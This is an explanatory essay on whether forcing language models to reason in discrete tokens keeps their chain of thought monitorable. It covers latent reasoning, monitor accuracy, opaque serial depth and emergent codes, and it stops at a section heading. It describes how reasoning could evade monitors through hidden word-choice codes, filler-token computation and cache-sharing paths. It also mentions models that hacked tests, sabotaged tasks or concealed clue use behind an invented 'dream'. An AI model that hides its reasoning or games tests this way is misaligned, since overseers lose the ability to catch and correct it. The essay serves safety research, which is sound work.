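# Does forcing a model to reason in discrete tokens keep its reasoning monitorable?

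## How a model reasons in text, and what a monitor reads

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Many current models write intermediate text before they answer a question or take an action, and researchers call that text the chain of thought (CoT). Around 2022, people noticed that models did better on hard problems when asked to work step by step. Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning models", which they train to do this at length without being asked. The chain of thought is mostly ordinary language, so people and other models can read it. AI developers now rely on this for safety, running software that checks the chain of thought for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage.

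The arithmetic inside a network doesn't require words. A model calculates with long lists of numbers and commits to a word only at the end of each step. Some researchers have built models that instead pass the numbers directly to the next step. This raises the question of why reasoning in words is readable. It could be because the model has to choose each word from a fixed list, or because it learned those words from human writing.

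### From text to token and back

Models read and write tokens. A token is one item from a model's fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design from 2017, and a transformer produces one token per pass. Suppose the question is "What is 7 + 8 × 2?" and the model has so far written "8 × 2 =" as its reasoning. The next pass goes like this:

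1. The model looks up an embedding for every token so far, including those of the question. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that training has attached to that token.
2. The vectors go up through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw in information from earlier positions, and a further operation transforms each position's vector on its own. The vector at a position after a given layer is a hidden state.
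3. At the top, the model compares the hidden state of the last position, here the one at "=", with every entry in the vocabulary. Each entry gets a score, and the scores become probabilities. "16" might get 0.97, with the rest spread over "14", "18" and thousands of others.
4. A sampling routine draws one token according to these probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one.
5. That token joins the end of the text, and the process starts again with a text one token longer.

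Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the loop in a form close to this:

$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(e(x_1), \dots, e(x_t)), \qquad P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens so far, $e(\cdot)$ is the embedding lookup, $H_t$ holds the top-layer hidden states of all positions, and $h_t$ is the hidden state at the last position. The matrix $W$ has one row per vocabulary entry, so $W h_t$ contains one score per entry. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to one.

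A few passes later the model has written "8 × 2 = 16, 7 + 16 =", and it can use the 16 as if the user had typed it, so the text works as scratch paper. Hao and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write out its steps and another to answer directly. The first got 42.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems right, and the second got 16.5%.

Step 4 discards much of the information in the hidden state. In the smallest GPT-2, that state is 768 numbers, while the token is one choice among 50,257, which is less than 16 bits of information. The token doesn't show how strongly the model favored 16 or which alternatives were likely. Attention in the new pass can still reach hidden states that earlier positions computed at lower layers, so later positions can use some unfinished work. But attention can't carry that work down to a lower layer. The model has to turn a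 result from its top layers into a token before a new round of computation can build on it from the bottom of the stack.

### Passing on the vector instead

The method that Hao and colleagues propose, Coconut, removes that last restriction. During reasoning the model doesn't choose a token at all. It takes the top hidden state $h_t$ and uses it directly as the next input vector, so that after position $i$ the inputs run

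$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots$$

On the same sum, the model would read the question and a marker that opens the latent mode. It would then run a preset number of rounds, using each round's output vector as the next round's input, before returning to text and writing "23". A transcript would show only the question and the answer. One of the vectors might encode 16, either alone or with two rival candidates, or it might encode a mixture that no word describes. Training rewards the vectors for helping to predict the text that follows, not for matching the written steps they replaced.

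This kind of intermediate reasoning is called a latent chain of thought, or informally neuralese. On the maths problems above, Coconut scored 34.1%, between GPT-2's scores with and without written steps. So reasoning in vectors provides some of the accuracy gain of written steps, but a person reading the output sees none of that reasoning.

### What a monitor can detect

A monitor is a person, model or classifier that examines a system's reasoning, actions or hidden states for a specified property. It is now often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the common arrangement, in which the monitor reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, with the aim of blocking a harmful action before it happens.

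Monitors don't all get the same reasoning text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as the summary a provider releases, and the explanation a user sees. A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would want, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, so a reassuring summary is weak evidence about the raw text.

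Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who built a set of evaluations for monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, follow Guan's group in distinguishing three kinds of property: outcome (did the model cheat on the coding task?), process (did it apply a certain theorem?) and influence (did a hint in the prompt sway the answer?). A monitor reading a chain of thought can predict one of these well and another badly.

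By definition, monitorability also depends on the monitor. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade a smaller model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer. On 59 test cases, it gave the right grade 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, although the mistake was visible in the text it read. Human reviewers rejected the claim because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

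Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that caused the answer. Nobody can observe all of that computation, so researchers usually measure faithfulness by proxy. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for instance, measures how much a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to slightly altered questions. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a written step as faithful only if the model's internal states encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output.

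Reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful. The evaluation nonprofit METR gives a toy example, using the sum from above, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model is given a maths problem it can't solve, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 * 2. After trying the problem and failing, it writes that it dreamed it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2, and gets 16. It does some more work on the original problem, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The model made up the dream, but it wrote out the multiplication and the addition, and a reader who knows the original problem can see that they don't belong in the solution. METR also tested whether a monitor could detect clue use in real transcripts without seeing the clue. OpenAI's o3 model, serving as the monitor, caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4%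 of those that hadn't.

### Why readable reasoning looked like an opportunity

In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) called the chain of thought a boon for safety researchers, since they could check it for things that a model left out of its final output. The fullest statement of this view is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper signed that July by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. According to the paper, reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model by rewarding success, mostly rewards the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the output, including an intent to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in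 their tests or sabotaged a task had sometimes written phrases such as "Let's hack" beforehand.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to continue. The first is necessity, meaning that a model can't solve some tasks without writing out intermediate results. The second is propensity, a tendency to reason in writing even when the task doesn't require it. They trust propensity less, because it might weaken if training penalizes long reasoning or if the model is aware that somebody is reading. Necessity seems more durable, because it comes from the transformer's design and because sabotage or escape from human control would probably take a lot of planning. They admit that this last point is open, since some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning.

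They combine these ideas in what they call the externalized reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought." They say explicitly that this doesn't guarantee monitorability, because the written reasoning may look harmless while leaving out something relevant. Bürger and colleagues have since found cases of this. They gave models a thyroid diagnosis task and looked at correct diagnoses that a model had almost no chance of reaching without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these diagnoses, but the reasoning, though readable, almost never mentioned it.

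The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, soon took up the argument. Its *Issue Brief* of January 2026 advises developers to prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, all else being equal, until other methods offer similar insight. It also asks them to publish monitorability evaluations. The outlook has worsened since. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude from two imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening in the frontier models they test.

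### Three claims inside the question

The idea that discrete tokens keep reasoning monitorable bundles together three claims, which need different evidence.

The capacity claim is that discretization limits how much information passes from one step to the next. This is plausible, since a GPT-2 token holds 16 bits while the model's hidden state has 768 numbers. But the limit applies to each step, so a chain of a thousand tokens can carry a thousand times as much. Attention also passes some information between steps without going through the tokens.

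The necessity claim is that hard reasoning must therefore go through the tokens. How hard the reasoning must be depends on the model. A large current model can compute 7 + 8 × 2 in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write out the steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bounds how long a chain of computation can run between two readable points.

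The readability claim is that the tokens keep meanings people can read. These bounds can't establish that, because calculating them requires deciding beforehand which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding either by testing whether the tokens let an observer answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by looking at what training optimized the tokens for. Training a model to imitate human text gives it a natural-language prior, a tendency to use words as people do.

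Capacity and necessity can both hold while readability fails. We could give a working model a second set of tokens to use only in its reasoning. Each new token would copy the embedding and scoring row of an old one, but the printed names would be shuffled. Where the model used to write "8 × 2 = 16", it would now write something like "violin under Tuesday moss the", which a reader could not follow. Every number inside the network would be unchanged, so each step would still pass on just as few bits, hard problems would still have to go through the tokens, and the answer would still be 23.

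Someone with enough transcripts would probably crack a fixed shuffle, but a code in which a token's meaning depended on its context would be much harder to crack. Korbak and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that models could give tokens "completely different meanings that we are unable to decode". They respond that pretraining on human text leaves current models with a strong habit of using words as humans do. Later training can change that habit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training, which rewards a chain of thought for being useful, has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training significantly.

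## How much reasoning has to pass through the tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each 16 bits long. Picking one token conveys at most 17 bits, while the hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a somewhat smaller model and gets a ratio of about 2,700.

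The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* says information is lost twice between the hidden state and the token, first when the model computes probabilities and again when it draws a token. Most of the loss occurs in the draw. Our model computes 131,072 scores from the 4,096 numbers in its top hidden state, so someone with all the scores and the model's weights could in principle recover nearly all of that state, but they couldn't do so from one token.

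But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because 65,536 bits of memory don't hold 65,536 bits of usable information. Some of the digits are rounding noise, and the numbers in a hidden state partly repeat one another. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore assumes that each of the $d$ numbers carries at most $B_{\text{eff}}$ reliable bits, and compares

$$d \cdot B_{\text{eff}} \quad \text{with} \quad \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|,$$

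where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. At one reliable bit per number, our hidden state would carry 4,096 bits, still about 240 times the token's 17. The advantage would disappear only if each number carried about 0.004 bits.

The length of the chain matters more for monitoring than the capacity of each token. A chain of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 17,000 bits, and reasoning models often write far more than 1,000 tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which models the limited bandwidth of attention, notes that with enough reasoning tokens, the bandwidth needed at each step falls to a constant. Limited bandwidth per step therefore doesn't greatly constrain a model that can take many steps.

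The limit on bits per token also does little to prevent a private code. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of normal-looking reasoning, and at every tenth token can freely choose between two equally natural words, such as "so" and "thus", those 100 choices can carry 100 bits. That is enough to spell out a message of about 21 letters, and a person reading the text would notice nothing. A model that didn't need to look normal could use most of the 17,000 bits that 1,000 tokens can carry. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mentions an argument that a tighter limit could encourage hidden codes, because training would then favor packing more into each token, but it isn't sure the argument is compelling.

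So the capacity claim is true for a single step, but the limit does little to make the reasoning readable. Counting bits also misses the main use of a token. When the model from the earlier example writes "16" after "8 × 2 =", the token conveys hardly any information in the technical sense, because the model already gave it a probability of 0.97. It is still useful as scratch paper, because it saves the next pass one of the transformer's limited rounds of computation.

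### The route that the token step closes

At each layer, a transformer computes vectors called keys and values from the hidden state at every position, and attention at later positions reads them. The software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. When a new position reaches layer 5, it reads the layer-5 keys and values of earlier positions, which are computed from those positions' layer-4 outputs. Attention therefore never carries a result down to a lower layer. Korbak and colleagues based their case for necessity on this, arguing that only the chosen token takes information from the late layers back to the early ones.

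The 17-bit limit doesn't apply to information that moves through attention. If our model has 32 layers, each position produces about two million bits of hidden states, and later positions can draw on the keys and values computed from them. But *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each hop through attention also moves information up a layer, so in a model with $L$ layers it can make at most $L$ hops before it reaches the top. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, but doesn't allow more hops.

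### Why long chains of steps need tokens

Some problems don't need a long chain. To add up a thousand numbers, you can split them into groups, add the groups at the same time and combine the totals. Other problems seem harder to shorten. One example is finding the final order of five different cups in a row after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and third, then move the last to the front". Each instruction rearranges the order the previous ones left, so the natural method is to go through them one at a time. You can instead combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes only about ten rounds for a thousand instructions, but the number of rounds still grows with the list, and nobody knows a method that needs a fixed number of rounds for every length.

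Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and may take any number of inputs. One pass through a transformer also has a fixed depth, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

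In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how this changes with the number of tokens a model may write before answering.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need an amount of memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
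| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal's results apply to transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with length. Their proofs of what transformers can do also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly generalized normalization step. The claim that a transformer can't solve the cups problem without intermediate tokens depends on the unproven but widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

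*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fixed number of bits per number, which is closer to real hardware. Without a chain of thought, these transformers fall into an even smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. For long enough inputs, such a model can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With $T$ tokens of reasoning, a transformer can be built to compute anything a circuit of $T$ gates can. The proof uses one token per gate. In each pass, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. The next pass can read this token at the bottom layer, which resets the value's depth to zero.

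They also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. The models learned the task with a chain of thought, even with few layers, but without one their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five options.

These theorems concern what some transformer could do with well-chosen weights. He et al. consider any trained model whose chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained. They prove that the model's accuracy can then be no higher than the best that fixed-depth circuits can achieve on the task, however the model was trained. In their main test, a model is given a starting orientation and a list of rotations, and has to give the final orientation, which is one of 60 possibilities. Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate orientation answered correctly for lists of every length up to 128. When the chain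 was replaced with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

The same group trained models to track the rotations without writing anything. Two-layer models could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. So a network can do more steps of reasoning than it has layers, and even a fairly shallow one can do a good deal in one pass if it is trained to. General-purpose models may use much less of their depth. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with many more layers, tracked just four rotations correctly 62% of the time with its chain of thought and at most 3% of the time without it.

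On two standard sets of maths problems, deleting the chain lowered open reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the chain is necessary, because nobody knows the fixed-depth limit for those problems. The models clearly relied on their chains, but a differently trained model of the same size might have needed less reasoning in its chain.

None of these results requires the chain to be readable, as He and colleagues point out. In the proof by Li, Liu and colleagues, for example, the chain of thought is a string of ones and zeros, each recording the output of one gate in a circuit. The model can't solve the problem without that string, and every symbol in it is discrete, but a monitor without the circuit diagram would learn almost nothing from reading it.

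### Opaque serial depth

Complexity results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. An overseer would rather know how much reasoning a particular model can do before it has to write its next readable token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth to measure this, and calculate bounds on it for real models.

They treat a network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or it may apply a suitably smooth function, possibly made of several pieces, to a single number. Many different circuits compute the same function, so they take the shallowest:

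$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes, $C$ ranges over circuits that compute it, and $P$ ranges over paths through $C$. Each circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without that restriction, a lookup table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow.

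Opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any stretch of computation between readable points. Someone marks which points count as readable, always including the input and the final output. If all of an ordinary language model's tokens count as readable, its opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass on the longest input the model accepts.

The paper works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

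1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That makes 2 operations in a row.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four incoming numbers by weights, which can happen at the same time and counts as 1. Adding four numbers in pairs takes 2 more, and replacing negatives with zero takes 1. That makes 4.
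3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2). That makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs many more than nine operations, but no path from input to output passes through more than nine.

The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest version in the paper, with one billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention looks back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four can look back over the whole text of $T$ tokens, and each has a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$. Looking up the embedding adds 19, and normalizing the last hidden state and scoring the vocabulary add 29. At the maximum length, where $\log_2 T$ is 15, this gives

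$$19 + 22 \cdot 169 + 4 \cdot (151 + 30) + 29 = 4{,}490.$$

The version with 27 billion parameters has 27 times as many parameters as the smaller model, but its depth bound of 11,662 is only 2.6 times as large. Text length has even less effect, since doubling it adds only 8 to the smaller model's bound. Both models' figures are upper bounds because nobody knows the shallowest circuit for either model.

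Most of the 4,490 operations are routine arithmetic, such as adding up long lists in pairs, so the figure should not be read as a number of thoughts. The total also depends on what counts as one operation. Redwood Research counts any function of two 32-bit values as one gate, and its rule of thumb for standard transformers is the number of layers times $(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17)$, where $D$ is the length of the hidden state. For the dimensions of the smallest Gemma model, that comes to about 2,000, less than half of Brown-Cohen's figure. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing designs under the same set of rules. By Redwood's count, no open-source model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000.

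The differences between designs are much larger than these differences in counting. In the next table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "grows no faster than this, up to a constant factor".

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
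| Recurrent network, which passes a state from each position to the next | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Transformer reasoning in continuous vectors | $O(L \, T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a recurrent network, a path can run from one position to the next through the whole text, so depth grows with length. If a model feeds its top hidden state back in as input, as Coconut does, the path can go through all the layers again at every step. With 1,000 such steps, a model the size of the smallest Gemma would have a depth bound of about 4.5 million instead of 4,490.

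The recurrent bound can be too pessimistic. Some recurrent designs, including Mamba and DeltaNet, normally process one position at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the positions in parallel with a modest increase in depth. Since the definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit, these models are only moderately deeper than ordinary transformers. Looped transformers, which run their layers several times before each token, multiply the depth by the number of loops, at least if each loop keeps its own cache.

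Some dangerous tasks may require serial depth because they involve planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't in general solve the problem of planning through a series of uncertain actions. Redwood makes a similar argument about tasks like setting up an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company, which would probably require developing and revising a plan. If so, a model with little opaque depth would have to do part of that planning in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it, provided the writing is readable.

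### Who decides what counts as readable

The definition includes that proviso. Shuffling the vocabulary of the earlier model left its calculations unchanged, but if we stop counting its tokens as readable, the longest opaque stretch grows from one pass to the whole chain of thought. The bound then rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for readability, one of which is question answering. Researchers set up situations where they already know the answer to a question, such as whether they changed the prompt or which method the model used, and check whether a person, or more often another language model, can recover it from the text. They can make the test harder by searching for questions that the text fails to answer. A failure may mean that the tokens are unreadable or that they never contained the relevant information.

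The other test is about what training rewarded. Tokens pass if training optimized them to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and other incentives were weak. The written reasoning of a model trained only on human text and human ratings passes easily. The written reasoning of current reasoning models probably still passes, but less clearly. Vectors trained only to help solve problems probably fail.

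When a model's training history leaves doubt, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest paraphrasing its reasoning without changing the ordinary meaning, giving the paraphrase back to the model and checking whether performance drops. If the model was using some hidden feature of the wording, the paraphrase will probably destroy that feature. Paraphrases can also hurt performance just because they look unfamiliar, so researchers may first need to train the model lightly on paraphrased reasoning. The check only works if the paraphrase can be turned back into something the model can use, which may be impossible for a vector.

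Researchers can reasonably disagree about how to apply these ideas. Some methods feed the model a weighted mixture of several tokens' embeddings instead of one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count this as readable, since the tokens and the training stay the same. Redwood Research counts it as opaque, because the model's training on human text did not include such mixtures. Over 1,000 steps, the depths measured under these two views differ by a factor of 1,000.

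Redwood's rule counts tokens as readable only if the model learned them from human-understandable data, nobody added new kinds of output, and nobody directly changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. A set of newly invented discrete tokens therefore counts as opaque, even though each one carries only a few bits. But written reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable. Redwood accepts this because it wants companies to be able to calculate depth before training a model. As a result, a low depth score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is legible.

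Redwood also considers a simpler rule that would accept any output of only a few bits at a time, whether or not it is language. This is the closest formal version of the idea that discreteness is what keeps reasoning monitorable. The rule would allow invented tokens, although they could be hard to monitor. It also has a loophole, because one pass could compute thousands of bits and store them in the cache, and the next several thousand passes could write them out. Each output would be tiny, but the system might behave like one with no limit on its outputs.

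### Work that a depth bound doesn't count

A model's depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence, but not how many calculations it can do in parallel. Redwood also concedes that some harmful behavior needs little sequential reasoning.

Transformers can do useful computation in parallel while producing filler tokens, which have no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting each digit modulo 10. For lists of 12 items, the model reached 66% accuracy when it had to answer immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% when it could produce a row of dots first. The dots contained no information about the problem, but each one gave the network another position at which to check a pair of items, and attention could then collect the results. On an easier task involving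 pairs, adding dots and repeating the input raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, almost as high as with written reasoning.

This doesn't contradict the theory, since filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. With a polynomial number of dots, a transformer remains inside TC⁰. In 2024 the effect also looked hard to obtain. The models learned to use the dots only if their training included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help. Commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler.

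Larger models have since gained this ability without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that Ryan Greenblatt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts from 18% to 34% by inserting 300 counting tokens before the answer. In their own tests, they gave open models problems like "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5, when shown examples and told not to reason in words, wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy rose from 29% to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

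To check that the filler positions were involved, the researchers took the cached keys and values from the dots in one problem and put them into a run on another. The first problem's answer then typically rose from around 236th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens to around 15th. They also found that in written reasoning, each intermediate result appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it. With filler, the results appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler, but were spread over many positions. That fits well with the theory that filler gives the model more room to compute but doesn't lengthen the chain of steps.

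This is a clear case where low capacity doesn't help a monitor. A fixed row of dots conveys zero bits to someone who has only the text, yet the model still does useful computation while processing the dots. Brauer and colleagues recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from the hidden states.

Filler tokens don't increase serial depth in an ordinary transformer, but in some looped transformers they can, because of a technique for saving memory. A standard cache keeps separate keys and values for each layer in each loop, so its size grows with the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a looped model called Huginn, describes a scheme that lets loops share space in the cache.

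Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but its cache has room for only five sets of keys and values. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. When the next token begins its own loop 1, attention reads the first slot, which now holds the previous token's results from loop 6. The new token can build on those results for five more loops, then store its own loop-6 results in the same slot for the token after it. Information can therefore pass from a late loop of one token to an early loop of the next through the cache, without passing through a chosen token.

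Each token can therefore add five loops to a single unbroken chain. Without cache sharing, no opaque path would be longer than ten loops, however much the model wrote. With it, 1,000 tokens could support a path of about 5,000 loops, even if every token were a dot. A trained model might not learn to use such a path, which researchers can examine by measuring what it solves without written reasoning. But reporting only the number of loops per token doesn't show that the opaque depth of a whole answer is small, because that depth depends just as much on the rules for sharing the cache.

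## Codes that agents invent over a discrete channel

Opaque serial depth helps an overseer only if the tokens at the end of each opaque stretch mean something to a reader. Researchers can test how much of that meaning comes from discreteness by removing human language and keeping the symbols. In the field of emergent communication, they train neural networks, called agents, to cooperate using a fixed list of symbols that initially have no meaning.

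### The signalling game

Most of these experiments are versions of the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One network, the sender, sees an object such as a red circle and emits one or more symbols. Another network, the receiver, sees the symbols. In a reconstruction game it must name the object's properties, and in a discrimination game it must pick the object out of several candidates. Both networks earn a reward when the receiver succeeds, regardless of which symbols the sender used.

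In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain that if the sender passes a continuous vector, learning signals can flow back from the receiver into the sender, so the pair amounts to one large network. Discrete symbols block those signals, so each network has to treat the other as part of its environment. Lazaridou and Baroni also express a hope that bears on monitoring: since human language is discrete too, discrete symbols might make it easier to connect an invented code to human language.

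A discrete channel also makes training harder. A network normally learns by calculating how a tiny change in each of its weights would change the error. But a tiny change usually leaves the sender's choice of symbol the same, and occasionally switches it to a completely different one, so the error doesn't change smoothly enough to guide learning. Researchers mostly get around this in one of two ways.

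One is policy gradient training, usually with an algorithm called REINFORCE. The sender draws its symbols at random according to its current probabilities. If the round goes well, training makes those symbols more likely for that object, and if it goes badly, less likely. On average, the sender's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\right],$$

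where $x$ is the object, $m$ the message, $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ the probability that the sender gives to that message, and $R$ the reward. The other way, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the choice during training with a blend of all the symbols. Symbol $i$ gets the weight

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((s_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((s_j + g_j)/\tau)},$$

where $s_i$ is the sender's score for the symbol and $g_i$ is random noise. The lower the temperature $\tau$, the closer the blend comes to a single symbol. Because the blend changes smoothly with the scores, learning signals can pass through it. After training, the sender goes back to emitting ordinary symbols.

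### Counting the perfect codes

Suppose every object is a red or blue circle or square, and every message is two letters, each a or b. That makes four objects and four messages. A code that gives each object its own message lets the receiver win every time, so all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes earn the full reward.

In 8 of the 24 codes, one position stands for color and the other for shape. The sender can put color in either position, assign the two letters to the colors in two ways, and assign them to the shapes in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 codes. Researchers call codes like these compositional, because the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Here is one compositional code and one of the 16 others.

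| Object | Orderly code | Disorderly code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | ab |
| Blue circle | ba | bb |
| Blue square | bb | ba |

In the disorderly code, the first letter still gives the color, but the meaning of the second letter depends on the first, since b means "square" after an a and "circle" after a b.

Orderly codes quickly become rare as the number of objects grows. With three colors, three shapes and three letters, there are 9! = 362,880 perfect codes, of which only 2 × 3! × 3! = 72 are orderly, or one in 5,040. Training doesn't pick codes at random, so we need experiments to find out which codes it tends to produce.

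The usual measure of order is topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects have similar messages. It uses two counts for each pair of objects. The first is the number of attributes on which the objects differ, and the second is the number of edits (inserting, deleting or replacing a letter) needed to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two counts across all pairs.

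The four objects above form six pairs. If we take them in the order red circle with each of the others, red square with each blue object, and the two blue objects together, the attribute differences are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. The orderly code's edit counts are also 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, so its topographic similarity is 1. The disorderly code's edit counts are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1. Every list has a mean of 4/3. Multiplying the deviations from the mean pair by pair and adding them up gives −2/3, and each list's squared deviations add up to 4/3, so the correlation is

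$$\frac{-2/3}{4/3} = -0.5.$$

(Ranking the counts first makes no difference here, because each list has only two distinct values.) All 16 disorderly codes score −0.5.

Even a code with a perfect score can't be read without a dictionary. Somebody who sees "ab" and knows that the code is orderly can't tell which of the four objects it refers to. Order only makes the dictionary shorter. With two attributes of 100 values each, there are 10,000 objects. A reader who knew that the code was orderly could work out all of it from about a hundred well-chosen examples, while an arbitrary code would require nearly 10,000.

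### When order appears

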